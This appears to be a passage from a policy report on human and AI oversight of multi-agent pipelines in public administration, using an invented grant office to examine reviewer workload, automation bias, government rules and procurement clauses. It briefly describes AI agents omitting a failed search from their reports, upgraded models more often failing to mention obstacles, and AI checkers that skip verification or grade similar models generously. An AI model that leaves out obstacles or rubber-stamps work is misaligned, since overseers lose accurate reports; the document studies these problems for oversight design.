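After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, Passi and Singh (2026) arrive at similar requirements in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a guide from the research institute Data & Society. An overseer has to know the system's limits, see what it does, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. Developers often supply only a pause button or an approval prompt, which is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable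 agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Their guide does not measure how many errors people catch under different conditions.

Reviewers can have authority on paper and still not use it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, interviewed 13 professionals from banking and human resources. The professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI recommendation. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists as a common mistake the assumption that operators know what to do and are able to do it. An official whose manager counts letters per hour may reasonably conclude that holding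 a letter back is unwelcome.

### Nineteen seconds a letter

Suppose a popular funding round produces 4,000 letters in a day, and three reviewers have seven hours each to approve them:

3 × 7 × 3,600 / 4,000 = 18.9 seconds per letter

In that time, a reviewer can see that a letter has the right name and a polite tone, but can't open the accounts. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. If finding and comparing the figures in a grant file takes ten minutes, the office would need about 93 more reviewers.

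| Time per letter | Letters three reviewers can check in a day | Reviewers needed for all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 4,000 | 3 |
| 4.5 minutes | 280 | 43 |
| 10 minutes | 126 | 96 |

Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more than their human reviewers can meaningfully examine. Reid and colleagues warn that it can set in unnoticed, well before any particular failure gets through. The office's records would show 4,000 human approvals even if no one had looked at a scan.

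A partial check catches only some of the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having AI reviewers running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts containing one wrong figure. The reviewers caught none of the 25 faulty drafts with no source lookups, 32% with one lookup and 48% with three. They caught every error only with nine lookups. People might do better or worse with the same number of lookups.

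The same experiment shows why a reviewer might stop checking. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes out of 600). When the reviewers learned that 2% were wrong, three in four checked nothing, which was the right choice given those figures. A hurried official may make a similar calculation but leave out the applicant's loss, because checking takes ten minutes of the official's own time, while the €18,000 would be lost by the association.

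Bad drafts also take up reviewers' time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors on a portal that uses AI to draft the doctors' replies. An office that plans its staffing around good drafts will therefore have too few reviewers when the drafts are poor.

### How often do people catch wrong output?

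Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an older study of this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

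| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers had the source in front of them and were trained to read it, yet even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a false suggestion. But the suggestions were simulated, and almost a third of the later ones were wrong, so the percentages may not apply to a working hospital, let alone a grant office.

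*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports a similar pattern in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were on their own. The paper adds that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. A ministry that assigns review to its newest clerks because the agents have done the difficult part would be choosing the people most likely to accept the agents' errors.

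Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias had paid online participants to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies of experts on tasks that matched their real work found much weaker evidence of it or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. These figures count only switches away from an answer the person had already given, and an official who sees a finished letter has not given one.

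People can also reject good advice. In 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the other one, and its advice still shifted their choices against women and Italians. A reviewer who often overrides the AI may therefore be overriding it in the wrong cases.

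The effort needed to make a correction also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In the grant office, approving a letter might take one click, while holding it means writing a reason, attaching the page of the accounts and sending the file back. The ministry could make the two actions equally quick at almost no cost.

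Records from real clinics show how much reviewers differ. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined 960 notes that software had drafted from recorded appointments. The doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited, and the average share of words each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An unedited note may have been right, so these figures don't measure how many errors the doctors caught. A ministry that saw the same spread among its three reviewers would still want to know whether one was careless or another was rewriting good letters.

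Human review can work well. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor can check a note about a recent appointment against memory, and the grant reviewer can't do that. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard for reviewers to spot. The intake agent's failure to report its failed search of the grants register is an omission of this kind.

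None of these studies tested officials reviewing letters from a chain of agents. They do suggest that the ministry's experienced staff will catch more errors, if they have the source and several minutes to review each letter, than new staff who have neither and are likely to do poorly.

### Does another AI's approval lower people's guard?

In the grant office, the official receives a letter marked as passed by the checker and might read it less closely because of the mark. No known study has directly tested a "checked by another AI" notice, so the size of any effect is unknown.

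The nearest evidence is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which quiz teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. But when both systems gave the same wrong answer, more than 10% of teams with a correct answer abandoned it. The harm was greater when one system repeated a team's own wrong answer and the other gave the correct one. Teams then rejected the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

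Unlike a quiz team, which can see two answers, the official sees one letter and a mark of approval, and has more at stake. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, similarly warns organisations against over-relying on outputs that look verified. The grant office could hide the checker's mark until the official has entered the income from the scan. It could also say exactly what the check covered, for example with "Letter matches case summary" instead of "passed", so that the official knows nobody has opened the accounts.

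The ministry could run the missing experiment by showing the mark on a random half of the letters in a test with known errors. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, it would need about 385 faulty letters in each half. Several offices might have to pool their tests to reach that number.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that these policies assume people can do this effectively, without testing it. Green reviews the research and concludes that people mostly cannot. The policies therefore fail to correct faulty algorithms, and also make them easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the official who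 has the final word. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is blamed for harm they had no means to prevent.

Green's remedy is "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Under this rule, the grant office would have to show in advance that officials with 19 seconds per letter catch errors like the library association's, and it would almost certainly fail to do so.

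Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch errors, including a case that Green cites. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child neglect use a tool that scores the risk. When a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, the staff, who also had their own information about the families, were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. The 2025 survey also supports this view, since experiments on online participants may understate what trained officials can do in their own field.

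Walter (2023), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, cites an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Walter also cites research that supports Green's doubts. It found that judges would have sent considerably fewer people to prison, without any loss of public safety, if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations.

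These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not refute the argument about legitimacy. The Allegheny staff did well because they knew the work and had independent information. A policy that only requires a human reviewer does not guarantee that the reviewer will have that knowledge, that information or the time to use them. Green was still making the point about time in 2025, when *Green*, a university news item (Hindi, 2025), quoted the remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If the ministry told applicants that an official had reviewed every letter, it would mislead them even though the statement was true.

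### The dispute at the Agriculture Department

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants agents to do the work and report back, which is closer to having a human on the loop.

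Under Rojas's conditions, agents would have minimal privileges and would run without a person only where an agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected zone between them and the outside. The agency would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. These sensible security measures would limit what a hijacked or malfunctioning agent could reach. They would not stop the library association's letter, because the executor has permission to email applicants and an email with the wrong income looks normal on the network.

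At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop, mainly on grounds of security and responsibility. Phogat compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, which the giver still has to answer for. Most of the other officials Will quotes discussed governance in general and didn't take a side on whether a person must approve each action.

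Rojas is right that a department with too few staff cannot review everything, and the grant office calculation supports this. But the shortage results partly from the same budget decisions that make agents attractive. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) argues that public agencies are adopting language models because they want to do more with fewer resources, and that the tools could then help to justify further cuts. A ministry can avoid part of this problem by budgeting for reviewers' time from the start. A State Department official at the conference estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. At ten minutes a letter, that would be enough time for 12 proper checks.

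### Ways to use reviewers better

Reid and colleagues recommend a cap on each reviewer's load, set separately for each level of risk. The office would track signs of strain, such as how long items have been waiting, approvals per hour and how often reviewers override the agents. If the load passed the cap, the office would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more people. At ten minutes a letter, each grant reviewer could handle 42 a day. If 4,000 letters arrived, the queue would grow by 3,874 on the first day. The cap cannot clear that queue, but it makes the shortage of reviewers visible and forces a manager to decide what to do about it.

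The usual answer is to review by level of risk, so that people see only the letters where an error is likely or would do serious harm. Suppose 120 of the 4,000 letters refuse an applicant whose recorded income is within 10% of the limit. Checking these letters, including the library association's, would take 20 of the 21 available hours. But the sorting uses the intake agent's figures. If that agent reads an income of €410,000 as €140,000, the applicant appears to be well below the limit, so the letter is an approval and no reviewer sees it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assuring AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. The office would also need to leave time to check a random sample of the letters it had sorted as low risk.

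Buyers also can't easily tell from a system's accuracy how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one system needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. If those shares applied to the grant office, the difference would be 384 letters a day, or 64 hours of checking.

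Software can take over some of the checking, but perhaps not much. In *Beyond fabrication*, a cautious automated checker traced 23% of the numerical claims to the experiments behind them, and more than 90% of those matches were correct. The study advises sending the other claims to people without treating them as errors, since most turned out to be traceable. If the checker did equally well on grant letters, people would still have to review 3,080 of the 4,000.

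Reviewers may also lose the skills that make their review useful. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed decades ago that operators of automated equipment lose practice at the tasks they must take over when it fails. An official who has spent three years only approving letters may no longer be able to read a set of accounts with confidence. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a proportion of cases for people to decide from the beginning, though they do not measure how quickly skills fade or how many cases reviewers would need to decide to keep them. If a full decision takes 40 minutes, two a day would use 19% of each reviewer's time. These cases would also be useful immediately, because the office could run the agents on the same files, without acting on the results, and compare the agents' decisions with the reviewers'.

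Better tools let reviewers check more in the time that remains. Reid and colleagues recommend software that searches, groups and summarises agents' logs, so that reviewers need not read every line. Such a tool could list every file on which the search of the grants register had failed, which a reviewer could not tell from the letters. But it can find only what the logs contain. If the intake agent recorded €262,000 without noting which column it had read, a search would show an ordinary successful step. A summary written by a language model may also omit an important line, so the reviewer needs a link to the original entry.

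The tool is most useful once somebody has found an error. An official who notices that the intake agent misread an accounting template could use the tool to find every other application with that template. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers also need the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect. With those powers, the official could hold all the affected letters. An official who could only approve or reject the letter on the screen would correct one case while the executor sent the other letters.

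## What do current government rules require?

In the invented ministry, managers decide how long reviewers spend on a letter, which documents they see and whether they are tested. Real governments have begun to write rules that limit such choices. Most binding rules cover AI in general, while most documents written specifically for agents are guidance. They explain in detail who is accountable for a system, but give much less detail on how one agent should check another's work.

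### How binding are the main rules?

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's agentic AI addendum | June 2026 | Guidance, with criteria that an agency must satisfy to meet the standard | Federal agencies that use agents |
| Canada's agentic AI guide | 2026 | Guidance | Federal departments and employees that use agents |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | 2019, since amended | Mandatory for most federal departments | Systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them |
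| US memorandum M-25-21 | April 2025 | Binding on agencies, but creates no rights for the public | Federal agencies' AI, with the main duties limited to "high-impact" uses |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with most high-risk duties still to come | Law | Public and private bodies that develop or use AI systems |

The Australian document has the most detailed criteria for agents. It is the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology. Agencies "must" meet some of its criteria and "should" meet others.

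| Subject | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Make a person accountable for agents' decisions, keep a person in or on the loop, and explain how the system decides | Set up an orchestration layer, which assigns tasks to agents and manages errors |
| Design | Define each agent's goals, limits and place in the sequence, and build in self-correction and fail-safes | Define the points at which the system makes decisions |
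| Memory | | Control what agents store, for how long, and what happens when records conflict |
| Testing | Test how agents handle unexpected inputs, tools, their environment and memory | |
| Monitoring | Monitor each agent and the whole system | Set up a central "control tower" |

The DTA explains in the underlying standard that an agency has to satisfy every "must" to meet it. The notes under each criterion, which contain most of the practical detail, are optional unless stated otherwise. The DTA also calls the whole addendum best practice guidance, so an agency that ignored a "must" would fail to meet the standard without necessarily breaking a law.

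The criterion on decision points is only a recommendation (a "should"), but it deserves more weight. Its notes suggest human reviews and a way to escalate problems. The DTA warns that a lack of clear decision points and approvals increases the risk of cascading errors, in which one agent's mistake spreads to the next.

The Government of Canada bases its guide on two principles for agents. Bounded autonomy means an agent has tight, explicit limits on its data, tools and permissions, such as "read only" or "draft only". Recoverability means staff can pause or stop the agent and return the system to a safe state, using logs that the agent cannot alter. A person should confirm any action that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates records, unless its impact is demonstrably low and staff can easily reverse it. The executor in the grant office sends letters, starts payments and updates records,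 so a person should confirm each letter.

Limits on the agent alone are not enough, as one of the guide's examples shows. A service agent is allowed only to draft replies, but the ticketing system automatically closes cases after certain actions. During a busy period, the agent triggers closures and staff have to reopen the cases. An office therefore needs to know how its other systems respond to an agent's actions. In the grant office, for example, sending a letter also starts the applicant's appeal period.

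The guide tells staff to ask whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. The directive requires a department to complete and publish an impact assessment before putting a system into service. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, and a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

The main US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 shows no successor, and in late August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, still treated M-25-21 as the controlling text. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds contract requirements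 for language models, but lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires agencies to test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

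Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB does not set a numerical threshold for "limited". A pilot covering a tenth of the invented ministry's letters could have agents deciding 400 applications on a busy day.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the waiver test in M-25-21 as more permissive than the one in the Biden administration's M-24-10, but the two are worded almost identically. Other changes Langevin points out are clearer. M-25-21 adds an exemption for pilots and drops the earlier duties to give public notice of such AI and let people opt out.

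The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Its duties for listed high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but changes the EU agreed in 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already on the market.

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A ministry that built its own pipeline would be both provider and deployer.

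Several other governments have addressed agents directly:

- The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) insists, in DSIT's *AI Insights Integrated Agents*, that agents make no critical decisions "without human expert insight". A ministry would still have to judge whether refusing an €18,000 grant is a critical decision.
- Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts with limiting what agents can do, then covers responsibilities inside and outside the organisation and the design of meaningful human oversight.
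- Western Australia requires "explicit human gates for high-impact actions" in WA Government's *ADR 011* (2026), along with a risk assessment and records of the approvals.
- IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners issued guidance on agents in May 2026. It concerns security, so it offers little protection against an agent that misreads a column of figures.

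### Would the strict rules cover the grant office?

The EU's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether "natural persons" (individuals) qualify for essential benefits and services. The library association is an organisation, so its application for a wheelchair ramp would probably fall outside the list. If the ministry used the same five agents to assess individuals for hardship payments, the duties for high-risk systems would probably apply.

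A system on the list can also avoid the duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The supplier of a separate intake agent might argue that summarising a file is preparatory, but in the grant office the summary determined the whole decision.

The scope of Australia's standard is harder to follow. The DTA includes AI for administrative decision-making but lists "automated decision-making" as out of scope, though agencies may still apply the standard to it. Read literally, the standard covers the grant office if an official approves each letter, but perhaps not if the agents send letters on their own. The DTA may have had other rules for automated decisions in mind. An agency would still need to find out which rules apply, because the riskier design should not have fewer safeguards. Canada's directive avoids this problem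 by covering both systems that assist officials and systems that replace them.

In the US, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects certain interests, including a person's or organisation's access to government programmes. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision pipeline in a sensitive field without meeting this definition. An agency could argue that no agent's output is a principal basis for the refusal, because the summary only informs the recommendation, the recommendation only informs the letter, and the letter is only a draft for an official.

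OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) gives a stricter interpretation for recruitment. In OPM's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. If officials in practice approve AI output without reviewing the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. By this test, the grant office's agents would be high-impact if its reviewers had only 19 seconds for each letter.

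OPM wrote the memo partly to encourage agencies that it considered too cautious about AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, who calls the guidance generally a positive step. But Anex-Ries worries that AI can summarise and assess a candidate, recommend a decision and strongly affect the outcome without being covered by the high-impact safeguards. Agencies have often used similar reasoning in their published lists of AI uses.

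OPM argues that the official's own review, not the AI, justifies the decision. That is reasonable if the review works, but access to the evidence does not guarantee that it will. The radiologists described earlier had the mammograms in front of them and still often followed false suggestions.

OPM's conditions are in some ways stricter than the duties they allow an agency to avoid. AI that screens applicants must identify the document behind each finding, and the official must be able to open it. The agency must also establish the AI's accuracy through sampling. These conditions would have given the ministry a better chance of stopping the library association's letter than a general duty of human oversight would. However, they are OPM's views on hiring, and each agency decides for itself whether a use is high-impact. When an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, OMB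 requires it to publish a summary of that decision, so outsiders can at least examine the reasoning.

### How well do the rules address errors in a pipeline?

The experiments on agents and reviewers suggest four questions to ask about each rule.

| Instrument | Does it cover the whole pipeline? | Must AI checkers be independent of the drafter? | Must the office measure error rates? | Must human review be staffed and tested? |
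|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's addendum | Yes, including outside agents | Not under its design, testing or monitoring criteria | It must test agents, but success rates appear only in the notes | It must provide oversight, with no staffing level or test of reviewers |
| Canada's guide | Yes | No | It should do spot checks and compare agents with human experts | It should have a staffing plan and watch for overreliance |
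| Canada's directive | Yes, if the pipeline makes or supports the decision | No, though experts must review higher-impact systems | It must test and monitor, with no set measure of error | Staff need training, and a person decides at the upper two levels |
| M-25-21 | Only the parts that use AI | No, though an official outside the project reviews the impact assessment | It must test and monitor, with no set measure of error | Operators need training and assessment, with no staffing level |
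| EU AI Act | Yes, if the pipeline counts as one AI system | No | The provider must state the system's accuracy | Reviewers need competence, authority and support, with no test of what they catch |

Testing the agents one at a time can hide how often the whole pipeline goes wrong. Suppose each of the grant office's five agents does its own task correctly 98% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and no agent corrects another's, the share of letters without a mistake is:

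0.98⁵ = 0.904, or 90.4%

About 96 letters in every 1,000 would then contain a mistake, even though every agent would pass a test that required 95%.

The Australian addendum partly addresses this. Agencies must monitor the entire system as well as each agent, and the DTA's notes extend human accountability to results that several agents produce together. The DTA also tells agencies not to go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that the quality, governance and security of their data suit the level of autonomy. But in its notes on testing, the DTA suggests measuring how often each agent completes its task, and in the library association's case the letter was wrong even though the checker had completed its task correctly.

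The rules set few requirements for AI checkers. The DTA requires agencies to build in self-correction and fail-safes, and suggests "redundant checks" as one method. Two checkers that read only the case summary would count as redundant, but both would accept the summary's mistake. The DTA also suggests letting AI agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning. This needs few extra resources and may catch some slips, but when Song's experiment compared four ways for Claude to review its own work, a second review in the same session scored worst.

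The addendum's requirement for explanations has a similar weakness. Its notes suggest recording a model's step-by-step reasoning, which can help an investigator trace a decision. But Gong and colleagues found that an agent can cite the right evidence in its reasoning and still reach the wrong answer.

OMB instead requires independence between people. An employee who did not help develop the AI must review its impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see that reviewer's comments. The reviewer might notice that no agent after intake opens the attachments, and so catch the design fault before any letter went out. Under the EU Act, by contrast, the provider of a system that decides on benefits can generally assess its own compliance without an outside body.

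The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an error rate. Providers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The stated accuracy might also come from tests on clean digital forms, while the ministry receives blurred scans from village associations.

OMB requires tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and observing the results. The ministry could run closed applications with known answers through a purchased pipeline. But OMB does not specify what to count, so one agency might report wrong decisions while another reports only the forms that the system failed to process.

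Canada's guide recommends that human experts occasionally do the agents' tasks by hand so that departments can compare the results. This is one of the most useful suggestions in these documents, because an expert who starts from the original file can find an error that every agent shares. The guide lets departments decide how many cases to compare.

Canada's guide is also the most practical about staffing. It calls for a plan that sets out how much oversight a system will need and how the department will resource that oversight and deal with reviewers' fatigue. At ten minutes a letter, the grant office would have to explain in its plan where it would find 96 reviewers on a day with 4,000 letters. The ministry would therefore discover the shortage before launch.

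The EU's rules on human reviewers have more legal force but leave more to interpretation. A high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, and deployers must give them the necessary support. A regulator or court might have to decide whether 19 seconds of review per letter meets these requirements.

OMB requires "periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for operators. An agency might satisfy this with a short quiz about the software. A seeded-error test, which plants known errors in the work and counts how many the reviewers catch, would be much more informative, but none of the rules in the table requires one.

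Australia lets agencies choose between a person in the loop and a person on the loop, and the DTA gives a person on the loop as its example of suitable oversight. A person watching the grant office's system would see the library association's file pass through every stage normally. The ministry would need a reason to stop that file, such as an income close to the limit.

### Should the rules be more detailed?

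There are good reasons to leave agencies some freedom. The DTA (2026) argues that different uses need different levels of control. A chain that schedules meetings needs less checking than one that refuses grants. The technology also changes quickly. Will quotes Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, who says that many tools "have improved dramatically over the last year".

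Detailed technical rules can also turn out to be wrong. A government might reasonably have required every checker to come from a different company than the drafter. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that this rule could have cost offices money while doing little to stop two models from accepting the same false claim. Detailed binding rules can also cause delays. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months, largely because the technical standards that would help organisations comply were not ready.

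Flexibility has a drawback because agencies differ in their capacity to use it. Langevin accepts that agencies face different risks, but argues that this does not justify different procedures for managing them. The US Department of Homeland Security has a central structure for overseeing AI. The much smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still working out its procedures when it published its M-25-21 compliance plan. People affected by a small agency's decisions may therefore have less protection, even if those decisions matter more to them.

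Binding rules do not guarantee compliance either. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI rules could be verified. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses, although they demonstrably used machine learning. If governments want binding rules to have an effect, they also need someone outside the agency to check compliance.

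A government could set binding rules for what offices measure but let each office choose its own models and decide how the agents work together. For example, it could require every office to report how many finished decisions conflict with the original file and how many planted errors its reviewers catch. Such a rule would remain useful when the models changed, and officials who know the files could do much of the checking without specialist knowledge of AI.

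The main burden would be staff time. Comparing 300 letters with their files takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. An office that sends 4,000 letters in a day can manage that, but an office that sends 300 a year would have to recheck all of them. The required sample size should therefore depend on how many decisions an office makes and how much harm a wrong one could do.

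## What should a public buyer put in the contract?

An office can measure its own errors without anyone's permission, but if it bought its agents from a supplier, it needs the supplier's help to find the cause of an error and correct it. The best time to secure that help is before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

### What the buyer cannot see

Suppose the invented ministry buys its five agents as one product from a software firm, which rents the underlying models from AI companies. The ministry sees only a page for uploading applications and a folder of finished letters. It can't tell which model each agent uses, whether the drafter and the checker use the same one, or whether the firm has replaced a model. The product may also include a router, software that chooses a model for each request, so two letters in the same batch could come from different models.

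These details affect how far the ministry can trust the checker, because models tend to mark the work of similar models more generously, and even models from different companies can make nearly all the same mistakes.

An upgrade can also make one habit worse while most test scores stay the same, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which more often failed to mention obstacles. After a similar change in the grant office, more case summaries could leave out a failed search of the grants register, even though the letters would look the same as before.

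### Purchasing rules and model clauses

The main US rule on buying AI is OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). Under M-25-22, agencies must plan how to monitor a system's performance and avoid depending on one vendor. They should also consider whether to have contractors disclose their own use of AI, and should seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

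The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, has since written a contract clause for language models. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final version at the end of September. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones.

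According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an "agentic system" or a similar product that processes government data and has a language model as a material feature. It overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's standard agreement. Contractors must pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run the model, and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

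European buyers can use model clauses from a network of public purchasers supported by the European Commission. The network updated them in March 2025 to match the AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and audits. They leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the rest of the contract, so a ministry that copied them would still have to decide who pays for a mistake. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also offers model clauses, which distinguish between sellers that use AI while providing a service and sellers that supply an AI system.

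### Which models, and when do they change?

The March draft of the US clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have made contractors "disclose all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of winning it. They would also have had to give 30 days' notice before making a material change to that information or adding a new service provider. The draft is a useful precedent, but a list of systems is not detailed enough for a pipeline, because the ministry's whole product could count as one system.

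The ministry should ask the supplier to list, for each agent, the exact model version, the company that made it, any model that company adapted it from, and the other models the router may choose. The list should also state what each agent reads. If it showed that the intake agent reads the "application and attachments" and the other four read only the "case summary", the buyer would know before signing that no agent checks the summary against the accounts.

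The contract does not have to require different models for the drafter and the checker, because Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from mixing model families. The ministry can still use the list to see when a second approval may add almost nothing.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the final GSA clause requires a contractor to use reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one before replacing the old one. The trial lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that makes the system less truthful, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance.

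That seven-day deadline starts only when the contractor notices the harm. A contractor could change the intake agent's instructions, take two months to discover that the agent now misreads scans, report the problem a week later and still comply. The ministry should therefore ask for notice before any change to an agent's model, instructions or tools. For an urgent security fix, the contractor could make the change first and give notice the same day.

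Many suppliers cannot promise how long a model will remain available. When an outside company retires one, the GSA clause requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days and to make best efforts to provide the successor. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges in Kohli's panel. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire the model on 30 November. A contractor that used its full five business days would have told its customers on 7 October, leaving them 54 days to test a replacement.

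That could be enough time if the ministry already had a set of closed applications with known answers. Suppose the current version gets 2% of letters wrong, and the ministry runs the new version on 300 of these applications. It could reject the new version if 11 or more letters were wrong.

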